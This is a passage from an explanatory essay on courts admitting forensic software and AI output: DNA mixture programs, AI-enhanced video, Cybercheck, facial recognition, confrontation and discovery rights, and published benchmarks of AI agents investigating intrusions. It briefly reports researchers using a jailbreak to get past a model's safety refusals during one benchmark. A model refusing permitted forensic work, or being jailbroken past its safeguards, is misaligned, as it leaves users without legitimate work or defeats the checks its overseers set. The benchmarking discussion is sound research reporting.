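The opinion also describes these ratios the wrong way round. It says TrueAllele found it 5.88 billion times "more probable that defendant was a contributor" than an unrelated person. That confuses the probability of the DNA data with the probability that Wakefield touched the cord, which also depends on the other evidence. Sutton got this right, and added that a judge could require lawyers to describe the ratio in a way that doesn't mislead jurors. Criminal Legal News' *Probabilistic Genotyping Trial* makes the same mistake about a San Diego drug and gun case, in which STRmix gave a ratio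 of 540 million for one of five supposed contributors. Jurors will probably reverse the ratio too, since a state's chief judge and a specialist legal magazine both did.

The trial court had held a *Frye* hearing. This mattered because a slim majority of the Court of Appeals had ruled in *People v. Williams* (2020) that a judge should not have admitted another program's output without one, according to *The New York Court of Appeals Returns to Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (2022). At Wakefield's hearing, the prosecution called Mark Perlin, the founder of Cybergenetics, and two people from the state laboratory. The defence called no witnesses, but stressed in cross-examination that TrueAllele was a "black box" that used artificial intelligence to draw inferences.

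The Court of Appeals held that forensic scientists generally accepted TrueAllele. It also rejected Wakefield's argument that the software's source code was the real witness against him and that he had a constitutional right to confront it. DiFiore agreed that the TrueAllele report was testimonial, since Cybergenetics had prepared it for the prosecution. But she reasoned that source code cannot be cross-examined, and that Wakefield's lawyer had been able to cross-examine Perlin and the analyst who processed the DNA. On that reasoning, a prosecutor who offers a program's results as evidence against a defendant must still call a witness who can be cross-examined about them.

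### When the developer is also the tester

TrueAllele had gone through about 25 validation studies, and Perlin had co-authored most of them. In 1994, when DNA matching itself was new, New York Chief Judge Judith Kaye had warned about "self-validation by a small group." Chief Judge DiFiore gave several reasons not to worry too much about Perlin's role. The FBI's standards require developers to publish tests of new forensic technology, the journals disclosed Perlin's interest, and independent laboratories had done four of the studies. New York's forensic science commission had also approved the program.

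Judge Jenny Rivera disagreed, writing separately that the trial court should not have found general acceptance based on studies by interested parties when outsiders could not examine the program. She still voted to uphold the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming.

Sutton had gone further than DiFiore. He held that *Daubert* does not require independent authorship, since a journal's anonymous reviewers supply the independence. He compared forensic software to the COVID-19 vaccines, many of which came from private companies. But vaccine makers must submit their trial data to a regulator before selling a vaccine, while a peer reviewer usually sees only the manuscript. No American regulator approves DNA software in that way, although a few states have a body like New York's commission.

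*United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (Bove, 2026) is the most detailed recent ruling on DNA-analysis software. Pennsylvania police had found a gun in a bag with Anderson's identity card, and the state laboratory could not say whether the DNA on the gun was his. The TrueAllele program gave a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. The government presented 42 validation studies, eight of them peer-reviewed, and its expert had helped write seven of those eight. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, thought this mattered little for admissibility and upheld the use of the evidence in March 2026.

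Two other facts in the record support the ruling more strongly. Cybergenetics had run the same DNA data through five programs from other developers and got similar ratios each time. The defence could use TrueAllele and about 27,000 DNA profiles from a university laboratory to look for errors, but found none that affected the result. Anderson's lawyers also wanted the source code, a separate dispute that other courts have decided differently.

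The expert put the chance of a false match in Anderson's case at about one in 146 trillion. With only about eight billion people to test, that figure has to come from a statistical model, and it covers only coincidental matches, not laboratory error. If a laboratory mislabelled one swab in a million, the risk of mislabelling would be over a hundred million times larger than the expert's figure, and the defence can make that point to a jury.

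Bove also quotes the National Institute of Standards and Technology on such software. A 2021 draft of the institute's review said there were no accepted criteria for complex mixtures with little DNA. The final version, published in December 2024, dropped that statement but still said that too little data was public for an outside assessment. That seems a fair criticism of all these rulings. The programs are probably very good at the kinds of mixtures they have been tested on, but outsiders are less able to confirm this than they should be.

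### Where DNA evidence has failed

DNA software has a very good record in court. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) counts more than fifty rulings that admitted TrueAllele after a challenge and nine appeals, all decided in TrueAllele's favor. Sutton cites a similar list for STRmix. Prosecutors have lost when they skipped a step or when the method didn't suit the case.

In *United States v. Russell* (2024), a trial judge admitted STRmix results without holding a *Daubert* hearing. Relying largely on the draft review, the Ninth Circuit held that this was an error that could have affected the outcome. The Sixth Circuit had approved the same program, but the trial judge in *Russell* had no record showing that it worked on this kind of sample.

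In *United States v. Johnston*, a federal judge in New York excluded DNA evidence in March 2025 after a two-day hearing. NACDL, an association of defence lawyers, gives the reasons on its page *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*. Six biological relatives had used the comforter that the laboratory tested, the laboratory's capability had gaps, and the government had not given the laboratory the facts it needed. Relatives share many alleles, so comparing the suspect with "an unrelated person", as TrueAllele's figures did in Wakefield's case, does not help much when the DNA might have come from the suspect's brother. The judge also thought the evidence was irrelevant, because nobody disputed that the family's DNA was on its own comforter.

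### Video that the camera did not record

The best-known ruling against an AI tool concerned a video. Washington prosecutors charged Joshua Puloka with three murders after a shooting in 2021. He claimed self-defence. A bystander's phone recorded about ten seconds of the confrontation, and Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* notes that the unaltered recording was already in evidence. The defence also wanted to show jurors a version that a videographer had sharpened with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program. According to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, the prosecution's expert testified that the software added about sixteen times the number of pixels in the original.

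A digital picture consists of pixels, each with a recorded value for its colour or brightness, as SWGDE's *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* (2022) explains. Any program that enlarges a picture must add pixels the camera never recorded. Older methods use a fixed rule. "Nearest neighbour" copies the closest original pixel, and "bilinear" blends the originals on either side.

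Suppose a camera records two neighbouring pixels, with brightness 100 and 200, and a program makes each of them four times as wide. An AI enhancer has learned from many examples what sharp pictures tend to look like, and it fills in missing detail with something plausible. The last row is a made-up example of what an AI enhancer might do.

```
camera              100                  200
nearest neighbour   100 100 100 100      200 200 200 200
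bilinear            100 100 113 138      163 188 200 200
AI enhancer         130 125 120  25      205 200 200 195
```

The AI row has a thin dark line, with a value of 25, that could be the edge of a gun barrel, a phone or a shadow, or could be nothing. A camera pixel records roughly the average light over its area, and the first four AI values average exactly 100, while the next four average 200. The AI row is therefore consistent with what the camera recorded, but so are countless other rows with no dark line. No one can tell from the recording which row is right, and the enhancer generates one based on other people's videos.

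Puloka's videographer had worked with video since 1993 but acknowledged having no forensic training. He did not know what videos Topaz had been trained on or whether forensic analysts used it. The prosecution's expert, Grant Fredericks, testified that shapes and colours had changed in the enhanced version. He contrasted the enhancement with older methods, which give the same result in any approved program. According to Casebriefs, SWGDE also considers that machine-learning methods can make it hard to identify the processing steps and repeat them accurately.

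On March 29, 2024, the judge excluded the enhanced video. Washington uses the *Frye* test, which requires that the relevant specialists generally accept a method. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains that film-makers used Topaz widely, but the judge held that the relevant specialists were forensic video analysts, who had not accepted it. Criminal Legal News quotes the order's finding that Topaz had "created false image detail". The judge also feared a "muddling of eyewitness testimony", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024).

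The choice of which specialists count can decide a *Frye* case before anyone discusses accuracy. Anderson's lawyers wanted to include computer scientists and software engineers, because their experts said those fields had not accepted TrueAllele. The Third Circuit counted only specialists in DNA identification. In both *Anderson* and *Puloka*, the judges chose the forensic field closest to the task. That is sensible for *Puloka*, since film-makers want a clip to look good, while forensic analysts want it to be faithful to the original. It is harder to defend for TrueAllele, because the defence was asking about possible faults in the program's code, and forensic biologists are not obviously the right people to ask about those.

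The ruling comes from one trial court, where the defence had brought a witness who couldn't explain the tool, so it does not make AI enhancement inadmissible everywhere. A better-prepared party could take sharp footage of people holding phones, guns and keys, degrade it to the quality of the bystander's clip, run Topaz on it, and count how often the enhancer changed one object into another. A high error count would justify excluding such videos, and a low one would at least give a judge something to weigh. Casebriefs reports that Puloka's other expert could work from the original, so losing the enhanced version did him little harm.

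### Cybercheck

The claims made for Cybercheck were much bolder than those made for Topaz. Global Intelligence, a Canadian company, sold Cybercheck to American police as a way to place a person at a crime scene using only open-source data, meaning information anyone can find online without a warrant. The company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified that the software assembled a suspect's email addresses, social media accounts and other traces into a "cyber profile". It then supposedly found where that profile had come into contact with wireless networks near the crime. He claimed an accuracy above 90 percent.

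Cybercheck's claim should have worried prosecutors from the start, because records of which phone came near which router are normally held in the router, in the phone or by a company, not on the open internet. Its reports gave a place, a time and a percentage, but not the underlying data, which the company said it did not keep. A defence expert therefore couldn't trace a result to its source or repeat the search.

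Some juries heard the evidence anyway, including in murder trials in Akron, Ohio, that ended in convictions. Defence lawyers there found problems with the tool when they began comparing its reports. In the murder case against Phillip Mendoza, two reports were almost identical, except that one placed him at the scene on the day of the shooting and the other on a later date. The tool should not have given the same reading for two different days if it was measuring something real.

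A New York State judge excluded Cybercheck because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted, and an Ohio judge excluded it after Mosher refused to disclose how it worked. Akron-area prosecutors withdrew it from murder cases instead of defending it. Withdrawing the evidence protects the defendant in that case but leaves no ruling for lawyers elsewhere to cite. It also does not, by itself, help people who had already pleaded guilty after hearing that software had placed them at the scene.

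### Why the DNA programs got in

The programs whose results courts admitted had been tested extensively on samples whose true contributors the testers knew. Interpreting a DNA mixture is similar enough from case to case for those tests to apply to new cases, and a witness who understood the program could explain it under questioning. Topaz had neither the tests nor such a witness, and Cybercheck's founder would not explain his method. Secrecy about how a program worked did not decide these cases, and neither did its developers' financial interest. TrueAllele's source code was a trade secret, yet judges in many states admitted its results.

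Wide use in crime laboratories also helps software gain admission, because judges treat it as evidence of general acceptance. They treat earlier rulings the same way. Sutton's opinion lists about ten of them, Bove's relies on Sutton's, and Cybergenetics now advertises Bove's. Each ruling makes the next one easier, although most involved no new test of the software. This favours prosecutors, whose laboratories create the wide use. Judges have sometimes required very little use, as when the Second Circuit in 2020 accepted a DNA program that only one laboratory had used.

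If the investigator kept no record of the payroll agent's steps, the agent would be closer to Cybercheck than to STRmix, because it names a person and nobody could retrace how it identified them.

### The match that never reaches the courtroom

All these rulings concern program output that someone offered as evidence. Police usually use facial recognition to find suspects instead. The software compares a face from, say, a shop's camera with a database of photographs and returns the closest candidates. Police policies commonly call the result an investigative lead, meaning it may tell officers whom to look at but cannot by itself justify an arrest. Prosecutors then build the trial on other evidence, so judges don't have to decide whether the software is reliable under *Daubert* or *Frye*.

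This can be a sound way to use an unreliable tool, just as detectives can use a doubtful tip if they check it. Problems arise when the other evidence depends on the match. The most common example is a photo line-up, in which officers place a photograph of the software's candidate among photographs of other people and ask a witness to pick out the culprit.

When a suspect is found by facial recognition, the software has already searched a very large number of faces for the one most like the culprit's. Suppose one innocent person in a million looks enough like the culprit to fool both the program and the witness. A database of ten million photographs will contain about ten such people, and the search is very good at finding them. If the witness then picks the suspect from a line-up, that mostly confirms that he resembles the culprit, which was already known from the search. A jury told only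 that the witness picked him out of six photographs will think the evidence much stronger than it is.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his family, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition had led them from a blurry image of the thief to an old driving licence photograph of Williams. They then showed a line-up to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she chose Williams. Prosecutors dropped the case. He might have gone to trial on the identification alone if he had looked a little more like the thief or had lacked the money for a lawyer.

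A facial recognition match that isn't used at trial can also be left out of the case file. Criminal Legal News argues that police have a reason to leave AI steps out of their reports, since disclosure gives the defence grounds to challenge the identification under the Fourth Amendment and the rules of evidence. The defence would want to know how many candidates the program returned, where the defendant ranked, whether an officer had edited the image before searching, and whether anyone had looked into the other candidates. A report that describes only a successful line-up omits all of this.

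A prosecutor who openly offers results from a well-tested DNA program faces a two-day hearing, while a less reliable facial match can shape the whole case without one. An exclusion rule cannot fix this, because the prosecution does not offer the match as evidence. Williams's 2024 settlement, which binds only Detroit, bars the city's police from arresting anyone on the basis of a facial recognition result, or of a line-up that follows directly from one, without independent evidence linking the person to the crime.

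## Can the accused examine the software?

Suppose prosecutors charge the former employee in the payroll case, and the judge lets the jury see the AI agent's report. If a human analyst had written it, her lawyer could question him under oath. The Sixth Amendment's Confrontation Clause mainly gives a defendant the right to cross-examine the witnesses against her, but most American courts hold that software is not a witness. Her lawyer could question the investigator who ran the agent, but would therefore have no clear constitutional right to examine the agent itself.

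The right would not apply in a civil suit. Either way, her lawyer can ask a judge for the agent's logs, its code or a copy to test, and what he gets will probably matter more than whether the constitutional right applies.

### Why a printout is not a witness

The modern law begins with *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), in which the Supreme Court held that prosecutors generally cannot use a "testimonial" statement unless the person who made it testifies at trial, or is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine them. A testimonial statement is, roughly, a solemn one made to establish a fact, such as an answer to a police interrogator. The Court was thinking of an old English practice in which magistrates questioned witnesses in private and the Crown used the written answers at trial.

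Courts that exempt machines generally reason like this:

1. The Confrontation Clause covers only testimonial hearsay.
2. Only a person can make a hearsay statement, and a machine is not a person.
3. The Clause therefore does not cover a machine's printout.

Roth's *Machine Testimony* (2017) lists rulings of this kind on breath tests, blood analysers, red-light cameras and satellite maps. In one, a man arrested near the Mexican border said he had been on the Mexican side. An officer had typed her GPS coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a labelled pin north of the border. The Ninth Circuit accepted that a pin placed by hand would be "classic hearsay", but held that one placed by the program was not.

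The argument has two weaknesses. The definition of hearsay comes from the evidence rules, while the Constitution uses the word "witnesses". A printout is also often partly the work of people, which is why the Supreme Court has ruled for defendants in its laboratory cases.

In *Melendez-Diaz*, the cocaine case, the Court held that analysts who certify results are witnesses, because an analyst can be careless or dishonest. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), prosecutors called an analyst, but not the one who had measured the defendant's blood alcohol. The state court found this acceptable because the original analyst had merely copied a number from a machine. The Supreme Court disagreed because the original analyst's report also stated that the sample had arrived with its seal intact and that he had followed the procedure, and his substitute knew nothing about either. Justice Sonia Sotomayor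 added that the Court was not deciding whether prosecutors could offer only raw data generated by a machine.

In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether one analyst could present another's findings. Elizabeth Rast had tested suspected drugs for the prosecution but had left the laboratory before the trial. Another analyst, Greggory Longoni, told the jury what her notes recorded and gave his own opinion that the items were drugs. The Arizona appeals court held that he had mentioned her notes only to explain his opinion. All nine justices voted to set that judgment aside. The notes supported Longoni's opinion only if they were true, so he had in effect offered them as true. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS addresses half of the Confrontation Clause analysis on substitute expert testimony* (2024), the Court left open whether the notes were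 testimonial.

Since *Smith*, judges have also disagreed about whether an expert may rely on such notes without mentioning them to the jury. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules heard in May 2026 that 88 decisions had cited *Smith* in about six months. Most courts that have faced the question seem to forbid this reliance as well. The highest court in Massachusetts has held that the state's rule allowing it "no longer comports with the right of confrontation". The Committee put off any change to the federal rule because it expects the Supreme Court to settle the question.

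All these rulings protect a defendant against statements by people who do not testify. Suppose a police analyst ran the agent in the payroll case and then left the force. Her note that she gave it the complete log is a person's statement, so prosecutors would probably need her to testify. The agent's list of forty events has no human author, so under the prevailing view prosecutors would not need to call anyone to be cross-examined about how the agent chose them. The defence can therefore confront less of the evidence when a laboratory hands more of its work to software. Justice Goodwin Liu of California's Supreme Court, dissenting in a blood-alcohol case, worried that courts might gradually rebuild the old English practice "through machines instead of magistrates".

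### Roth's case for treating machines as sources

Roth, the Berkeley professor who later suggested narrowing Rule 707 to computer-generated conclusions, starts with the reasons for cross-examining people, who may lie, speak ambiguously, misremember or misperceive. She argues that a machine that makes a claim can go wrong in comparable ways, which she calls "black box dangers". Its design may lead it to assert something false, its output may be ambiguous, and its analysis may be mistaken.

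The payroll agent could have all three faults. The vendor may have built it to name a suspect every time, it may write "high confidence" when no one has defined the phrase, and it may mistake a scheduled backup for a theft. Jurors would not see these faults in the report, and the investigator might not know about them either.

Roth's best example is the prosecution of Nicholas Hillary for the murder of a boy in northern New York. Two programs, TrueAllele and STRmix, gave different answers about whether Hillary was a likely contributor to a DNA mixture. By Roth's account, the prosecutor had kept looking until she found a program that included him. The judge excluded the STRmix result and later acquitted Hillary. Cross-examining a witness from one company would not have shown which program was right.

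She does not want to exclude machine evidence wholesale, because machines often do better than the people they replace. Instead she suggests several safeguards:

- Developers would test forensic software to the standards of the software industry.
- The opponent would get access before trial, and could change the inputs and assumptions to see what happens.
- Prosecutors would disclose a program's earlier runs, much as the Jencks Act makes them disclose earlier statements by their witnesses.
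- Judges would warn jurors about particular weaknesses, and might require a second program to agree.

The second-program rule would have ended Hillary's case before trial. The rule on earlier runs would need new law, because at least two appeals courts have refused to treat computer output as a "statement" under the Jencks Act.

Roth also thinks the Confrontation Clause should cover some machines, at least complex programs that the state uses in place of a human accuser. A defendant might confront such a program by reading its code, getting written answers about its assumptions, or having a defence expert present when the laboratory runs the test. No majority of the Supreme Court has adopted this view.

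### Would discovery and an expert be enough?

Sceptics can accept much of Roth's diagnosis and still see no need to change constitutional law. On their view, the defence should get the data through discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) and hire someone to check it. The evidence scholars Edward Cheng and Alexander Nunn argue that the law gives too much weight to live witnesses and should let opponents examine a standardised process directly.

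Annie Dookhan, a state drug chemist in Massachusetts, falsified results for years and testified in many trials, but cross-examination did not expose her. In 2017 the state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases connected with her. Retesting her samples would have been far more useful than questioning her in court.

In *Beyond Cross-Examination*, her reply to Cheng and Nunn, Roth welcomes their idea of direct scrutiny but denies that courtroom questioning is always a waste of time when evidence comes from a standardised process. That seems right for the payroll agent, because the investigator chose the prompt and the files, and questioning him is a good way to learn how he chose them.

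The defence needs access to the software to test it. Federal prosecutors must disclose favourable evidence and the basis of their experts' opinions, but these duties generally do not cover files that only a software company holds. The defence can ask the judge for a subpoena for those files, but the company may object that they are trade secrets.

### Pickett and the source code

*Pickett* is the leading ruling against that objection. In April 2017, two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police chased and arrested Corey Pickett and found a revolver and a ski mask along his route. Traditional analysis identified him as the main source of DNA on the mask, but the revolver samples were too poor for that method. The software TrueAllele, which New York's highest court later accepted in *Wakefield*, linked him to the revolver.

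Before cross-examining TrueAllele's co-founder, Mark Perlin, at a *Frye* hearing, the defence asked for the source code. Perlin objected that the code was valuable to competitors, and his company, Cybergenetics, offered an inspection instead. According to Casebriefsco's *State v. Pickett*, a defence expert could view the code at a time and place the company chose, with its representative watching and cameras running. The expert, systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, replied that he could not document a proper review on those terms. The trial judge refused the defence's request.

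In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed a trial judge who had denied the defense access to the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program. The judges relied on a distinction that presidential science advisers drew in 2016 between whether a program's method is valid and whether its code carries out that method correctly. Validation studies can miss a coding fault that affects only rare inputs, and the judges found that nobody independent had checked whether TrueAllele's code did what it should.

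The court reasoned that trade secret law protects a company from competitors who would steal its work, and was never meant to hide relevant information from a criminal defendant. The judge can issue a protective order that limits who may see the material and how they may use it. To get access, a defendant must first show a "particularized need". Judges weigh whether the request has a rational basis, including support from an expert, how specific it is, how they can protect the company's property, and anything else particular to the case. Pickett met the test, and the court ordered access to the code, testing records, bug reports and change logs.

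Other courts have disagreed. A California appeals court overturned an order to disclose TrueAllele's code in 2015, and *Wakefield* held that the code was not a witness. These courts might reasonably ask how often reading code changes anything. The *Pickett* judges said that a review of New York City's own DNA program had found it unreliable, and that coding errors in STRmix had led to misleading results. STRmix (2021) replied that some briefs in the case had misdescribed its software, and the program's creators have said that the errors they disclosed could only understate the evidence against a suspect. An expert who reviewed a breath-testing device used in New Jersey reported 19,500 errors, nine of which he thought could affect a reading. The court still admitted the results, partly because he could not say with reasonable certainty that any of them had been wrong, but the state's supreme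 court ordered changes.

Code review finds faults, but it seldom proves that one of them changed the result in a particular case. An expert who finds a fault while bound by a protective order may not be free to tell other defendants' lawyers.

### Arteaga and the match that stayed out of court

Two years later the same court went further in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). After an armed robbery at a shop in New Jersey, the state's centre found no match for the robber's face. Detectives then sent the footage to the New York police, whose facial recognition search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses picked him out of photo line-ups. The prosecution planned to rely on the witnesses rather than the software.

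Arteaga's lawyers asked about the program and its error rates, the photograph police had searched with and any edits to it, the other candidates, and the analyst who chose among them. The appeals court ordered disclosure, reasoning that the defence could use the information to challenge the quality of the investigation and raise reasonable doubt, and that because the technology was so new, nobody could tell in advance whether the material would help Arteaga.

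This was a sensible extension of *Pickett*, because a bad match can mislead later witnesses. It also shows that the defence can often ask for something more useful than source code. If the program had ranked five other men above Arteaga, the defence would want their names far more than the code.

### What would help against a large AI model?

TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, which a specialist can read given time. The code that runs a large language model is usually much shorter, and it mostly describes how to multiply very large tables of numbers, called weights. Nobody can yet fully trace how the weights produce a particular answer. Roth's later chapter, *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, accepts that transparency has limits for deep neural networks.

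Welton (2024), writing in the *Stanford Law Review*, argues that the kind of machine should determine which rights of confrontation would be meaningful. For an agent built on a large model, the options compare roughly like this:

| Access to | What an expert could learn | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Whether the surrounding software cut files short or misread times | Does not explain the model's choices |
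| Weights | How the exact model behaves, with some view of its internal activity | Very hard to interpret, and costly to the provider if they leak |
| Training data | Whether published test cases were in it, and whom it represents | Far too large to read |
| Logs | What the agent read, searched for and wrote, including abandoned runs | The model's stated reasons may not be its real ones |
| Validation data | Which kinds of case it got wrong, and how often | Test cases may not resemble this one |
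| Working copy | How the answer changes when the facts change | Needs the right version and settings |

An AI agent consists of a model and ordinary programs that feed it files and run its commands. The source code of those programs deserves more attention than it gets. If one of them dropped every log line after the first million without warning, a code reviewer could find the fault without understanding the model.

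A working copy is probably the best substitute for cross-examination, because the defence can change the input and see whether the agent's answer changes. Suppose the investigator's files mentioned that the former employee had been dismissed. Her expert could run the agent on the same logs twenty times with that fact and twenty times without it. If the agent named her nineteen times with the fact and five times without, its identification of her depended heavily on the dismissal, though the jury would attribute it to the logs. The expert could show this without knowing how the model weighed the dismissal.

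Testing a working copy also exposes fewer secrets than reading code. The provider can run the model on its own machines and let the expert send it inputs, without handing over the weights. A company that already sells public access to a model has a weak trade-secret objection to letting an expert test it. It may have a stronger objection to releasing the weights, since a competitor who obtained them could copy the whole product, and a protective order would do little to repair the harm.

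Meltzer (2024), in *Why Black Box AI Evidence Should Not Be Allowed in Criminal Cases*, would exclude this evidence entirely, and stresses that machine-learning systems will inevitably make some errors. Human experts also make errors, so fallibility alone can't justify exclusion. The argument is stronger when the defence can't measure the system's errors or test whether it erred in the case at hand. The draft note to Rule 707 is less strict, making independent access to the software one factor among several.

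### What the former employee's lawyer should request

*Pickett* rewards specific requests backed by an expert, so "everything about the AI" is a poor start. In the payroll case, a lawyer with a limited budget might ask for these, in roughly this order:

1. The complete log export and every other file the agent read.
2. The record of automated steps for every run, including runs that named the contractor or nobody.
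3. The investigator's prompts, the vendor's standing instructions, and all drafts of the report.
4. The exact model version and settings, with access to a working copy.
5. The case-by-case results of any validation study, and known faults in that version.
6. The code of the software around the model, if the expert finds signs that it mishandled the files.

A defendant should leave the weights and training data out of his request unless his expert can name a test that requires them. In a civil suit, he can demand most of this directly from the company. In a criminal case, he should also ask prosecutors whether they or the police have results from any run of the software that pointed to someone else, since that would be favourable evidence.

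The accused should write to the company and the provider at once to ask them to preserve the stored conversations, because the provider may delete them on a schedule. A federal privacy statute may also stop the provider from giving a customer's conversations to a private litigant. It is usually simplest to ask the judge to order the company, which owns the account, to download the conversations or consent to their release.

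A provider that has retired the model may still be able to supply the stored logs, the dates on which it served that version, its published test results, its list of known faults, and an employee who can testify about them. It may also have kept the weights. Anthropic, for example, said in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A provider that still has the weights could put the model back into service for a few days of testing, and the dispute would be over the cost.

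If nobody can restore the model, the defence expert can rerun the agent's searches but not the step where it chose a culprit. The judge should count that loss against admitting the accusation, though not necessarily against admitting the forty log lines, which anyone can still read. Testing the provider's newer model would not show what the old one would have done if the investigator had left out the dismissal, since the newer model might name the contractor because it is better or because it is different.

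## How often are AI tools wrong in digital investigations?

If the former employee's lawyer obtains test results for the payroll agent, the lawyer can compare them with several published tests of AI agents on computer intrusions. In those tests, the better agents recognised most real attacks, but they also reported many harmless events as attacks and often missed evidence that no alarm had flagged.

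Four large tests came out between March and July 2026. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built by the same team at Amazon Web Services that ran the test. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, compared 23 models on the disks of hacked computers. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), from a Montreal university and Canada's defence research agency, tested 11 models on a wider set of exercises. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) came from two American universities and Google.

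| Test | What the agents examined | Models | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begimher and colleagues | Logs of activity in cloud accounts | One Amazon agent, underlying model not named | 794 alerts |
| Wang and colleagues | Copies of 10 hacked disks, plus alerts | 23, up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | 280 checkpoints |
| Jajodia and colleagues | Network recordings, memory copies, malicious files, emails | 11, up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 25 incidents with 229 questions, plus 135 alerts |
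| Anand and colleagues | Windows and Linux system logs | 5, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51 scenarios |

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger Claude and GPT models, so an investigator in December 2026 could probably do better than these scores. The models have improved quickly. In the Canadian test, GPT-4o answered an average of 58 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 81 percent for GPT-5.

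### Sorting real attacks from false alarms

Security software sends an alert when something looks suspicious. Companies receive more alerts than their staff can investigate properly, so triage is an obvious job for an AI agent.

To test how well an AI agent triages security alerts, Begimher and colleagues took 129 patterns from Amazon's records of past incidents and replayed them in test cloud accounts. A language model produced variations with different names, regions and timings, and security engineers rejected about 15 percent of them as unrealistic. The final set had 475 real attacks and 319 harmless events that resembled attacks, such as a partner company using access it was entitled to. The agent recognised 97.1 percent of the real attacks, missing 14. It dismissed 73.4 percent of the harmless events and reported the other 85 as attacks.

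According to Begimher and colleagues, experienced human analysts typically catch 85 to 90 percent of real attacks and dismiss 70 to 80 percent of false alarms. Those ranges come from security teams' working records. The analysts did not review the same 794 cases, so the comparison is rough.

The agent dismissed 82.7 percent of the false alarms about badly configured systems but only 47.8 percent of the false alarms about malicious programs. It could read Amazon's log of account activity, which does not show what runs inside a machine. The published rates for the four types of attack imply about 100 wrong accusations, but the overall figure is 85. If the breakdown is right, the agent dismissed about 69 percent of all the false alarms.

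The error rate can change a lot from one test to another, even for the same model. In the Canadian test, 80 of the 135 network alerts were false, and GPT-5 dismissed all 80. Anand and colleagues cut system logs into pieces and asked models whether each piece showed an attack. On harmless logs from an exercise run by DARPA, a US military research agency, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of 145 pieces and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 116. Both models caught all five attacks in that part of the test.

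### Finding what no alert pointed to

An agent can give the right verdict on an alert without investigating it. If most alerts about stolen passwords are real, an agent that labels every alert real and paraphrases it will usually be right. Begimher and colleagues therefore listed what a thorough investigator should discover beyond the alert, such as which storage folders the intruder opened. Across the real attacks, their agent found 41.9 percent of these items.

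Even that overall score of 41.9 percent may be too high, because the agent scored the same on its best type of attack and between 18.0 and 35.7 percent on the other three. Weighting each type by its number of cases gives an average of about 34 percent.

Wang and colleagues studied the same weakness more directly. They broke into ten cloud computers they had set up, then gave each agent a read-only copy of the disk and the alerts from a security product. Only 30 to 40 percent of the attackers' actions had triggered an alert. The rest had left only changes on the disk. Security experts turned the traces into 280 checkpoints, and an agent earned detection points for finding a problem, backing it with evidence and tracing it to its cause. Three AI models graded the reports, and their grades on a sample of checkpoints agreed closely with a human expert's.

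The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, earned 79.0 percent of the detection points, though its average covers only nine of the ten computers because it refused to work on one. Across all the models, the average was 75.4 percent for malicious files, programs and network addresses, which tend to set off alerts. It was only 58.8 percent for persistence mechanisms, the hidden ways back in that an intruder leaves behind, such as a scheduled task that reinstalls a program after someone deletes it. A conventional scanner did much worse, scoring 43.6 percent and 2.1 percent on the same two categories.

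Part of the problem seems to be that agents stop investigating once they have followed the alerts. When Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 a written routine based on how their company's incident responders work, its detection score for persistence mechanisms rose from 68 to 88 percent. But with the routine, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 scored 12 points lower on one of the computers, probably because it stopped looking after completing the listed steps.

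### Whole investigations

The 25 incidents in the Canadian test came from websites that train security analysts. Each incident had about nine questions, such as whether anyone had scanned the network and from which address. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 81.7 percent correct per incident but got every question right in only 8 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 80.7 percent and got every question right in 5. At that accuracy, a report with nine findings would probably have one or two wrong.

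One error can cause others. A model that fails to extract a malicious PDF from a recording of network traffic will also fail every later question about that PDF. Jajodia and colleagues list this kind of dependency as the most common reason that each of the two best models failed.

In some ways the test was easier than casework. The questions specified what to look for, and the answers to the exercises were already online, though the researchers tried to reduce the effect of this by rewording the scenarios and renaming the files. They also had to use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety rules, because GPT-5 had been rejecting some of the material as a policy violation. Without a jailbreak, the model might not finish the job for a police laboratory.

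### What "over 95 percent accuracy" counted

Khatiwala and colleagues used GPT-4 to extract names, email addresses and other items from a phone. They report an accuracy of over 95 percent, based on 40 correct items out of the 42 that the model returned. The phone's contents came from a contest run by Cellebrite, a forensic software company, and told a fictional story about a car thief. The researchers sampled every sixth row of the data and checked the model's output against the contest's solutions.

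With only 42 items, the true error rate is uncertain. A model that got one item in seven wrong would still make two mistakes or fewer about 5 percent of the time. The study also reports that the model found 100 percent of the relevant evidence, but this figure rests on the assumption that the model missed nothing.

An extracted item is correct if the phone contains it. The researchers also checked 72 links between items, such as which app an email address belonged to, and 68 were right. But two of the five links between an email address and an app were wrong, including one that tied an address to Twitter with no log to support it. Links like these matter most when an investigator wants to show that an account belongs to a particular person. The researchers also marked one link as valid even though it contained the email address with two missing letters.

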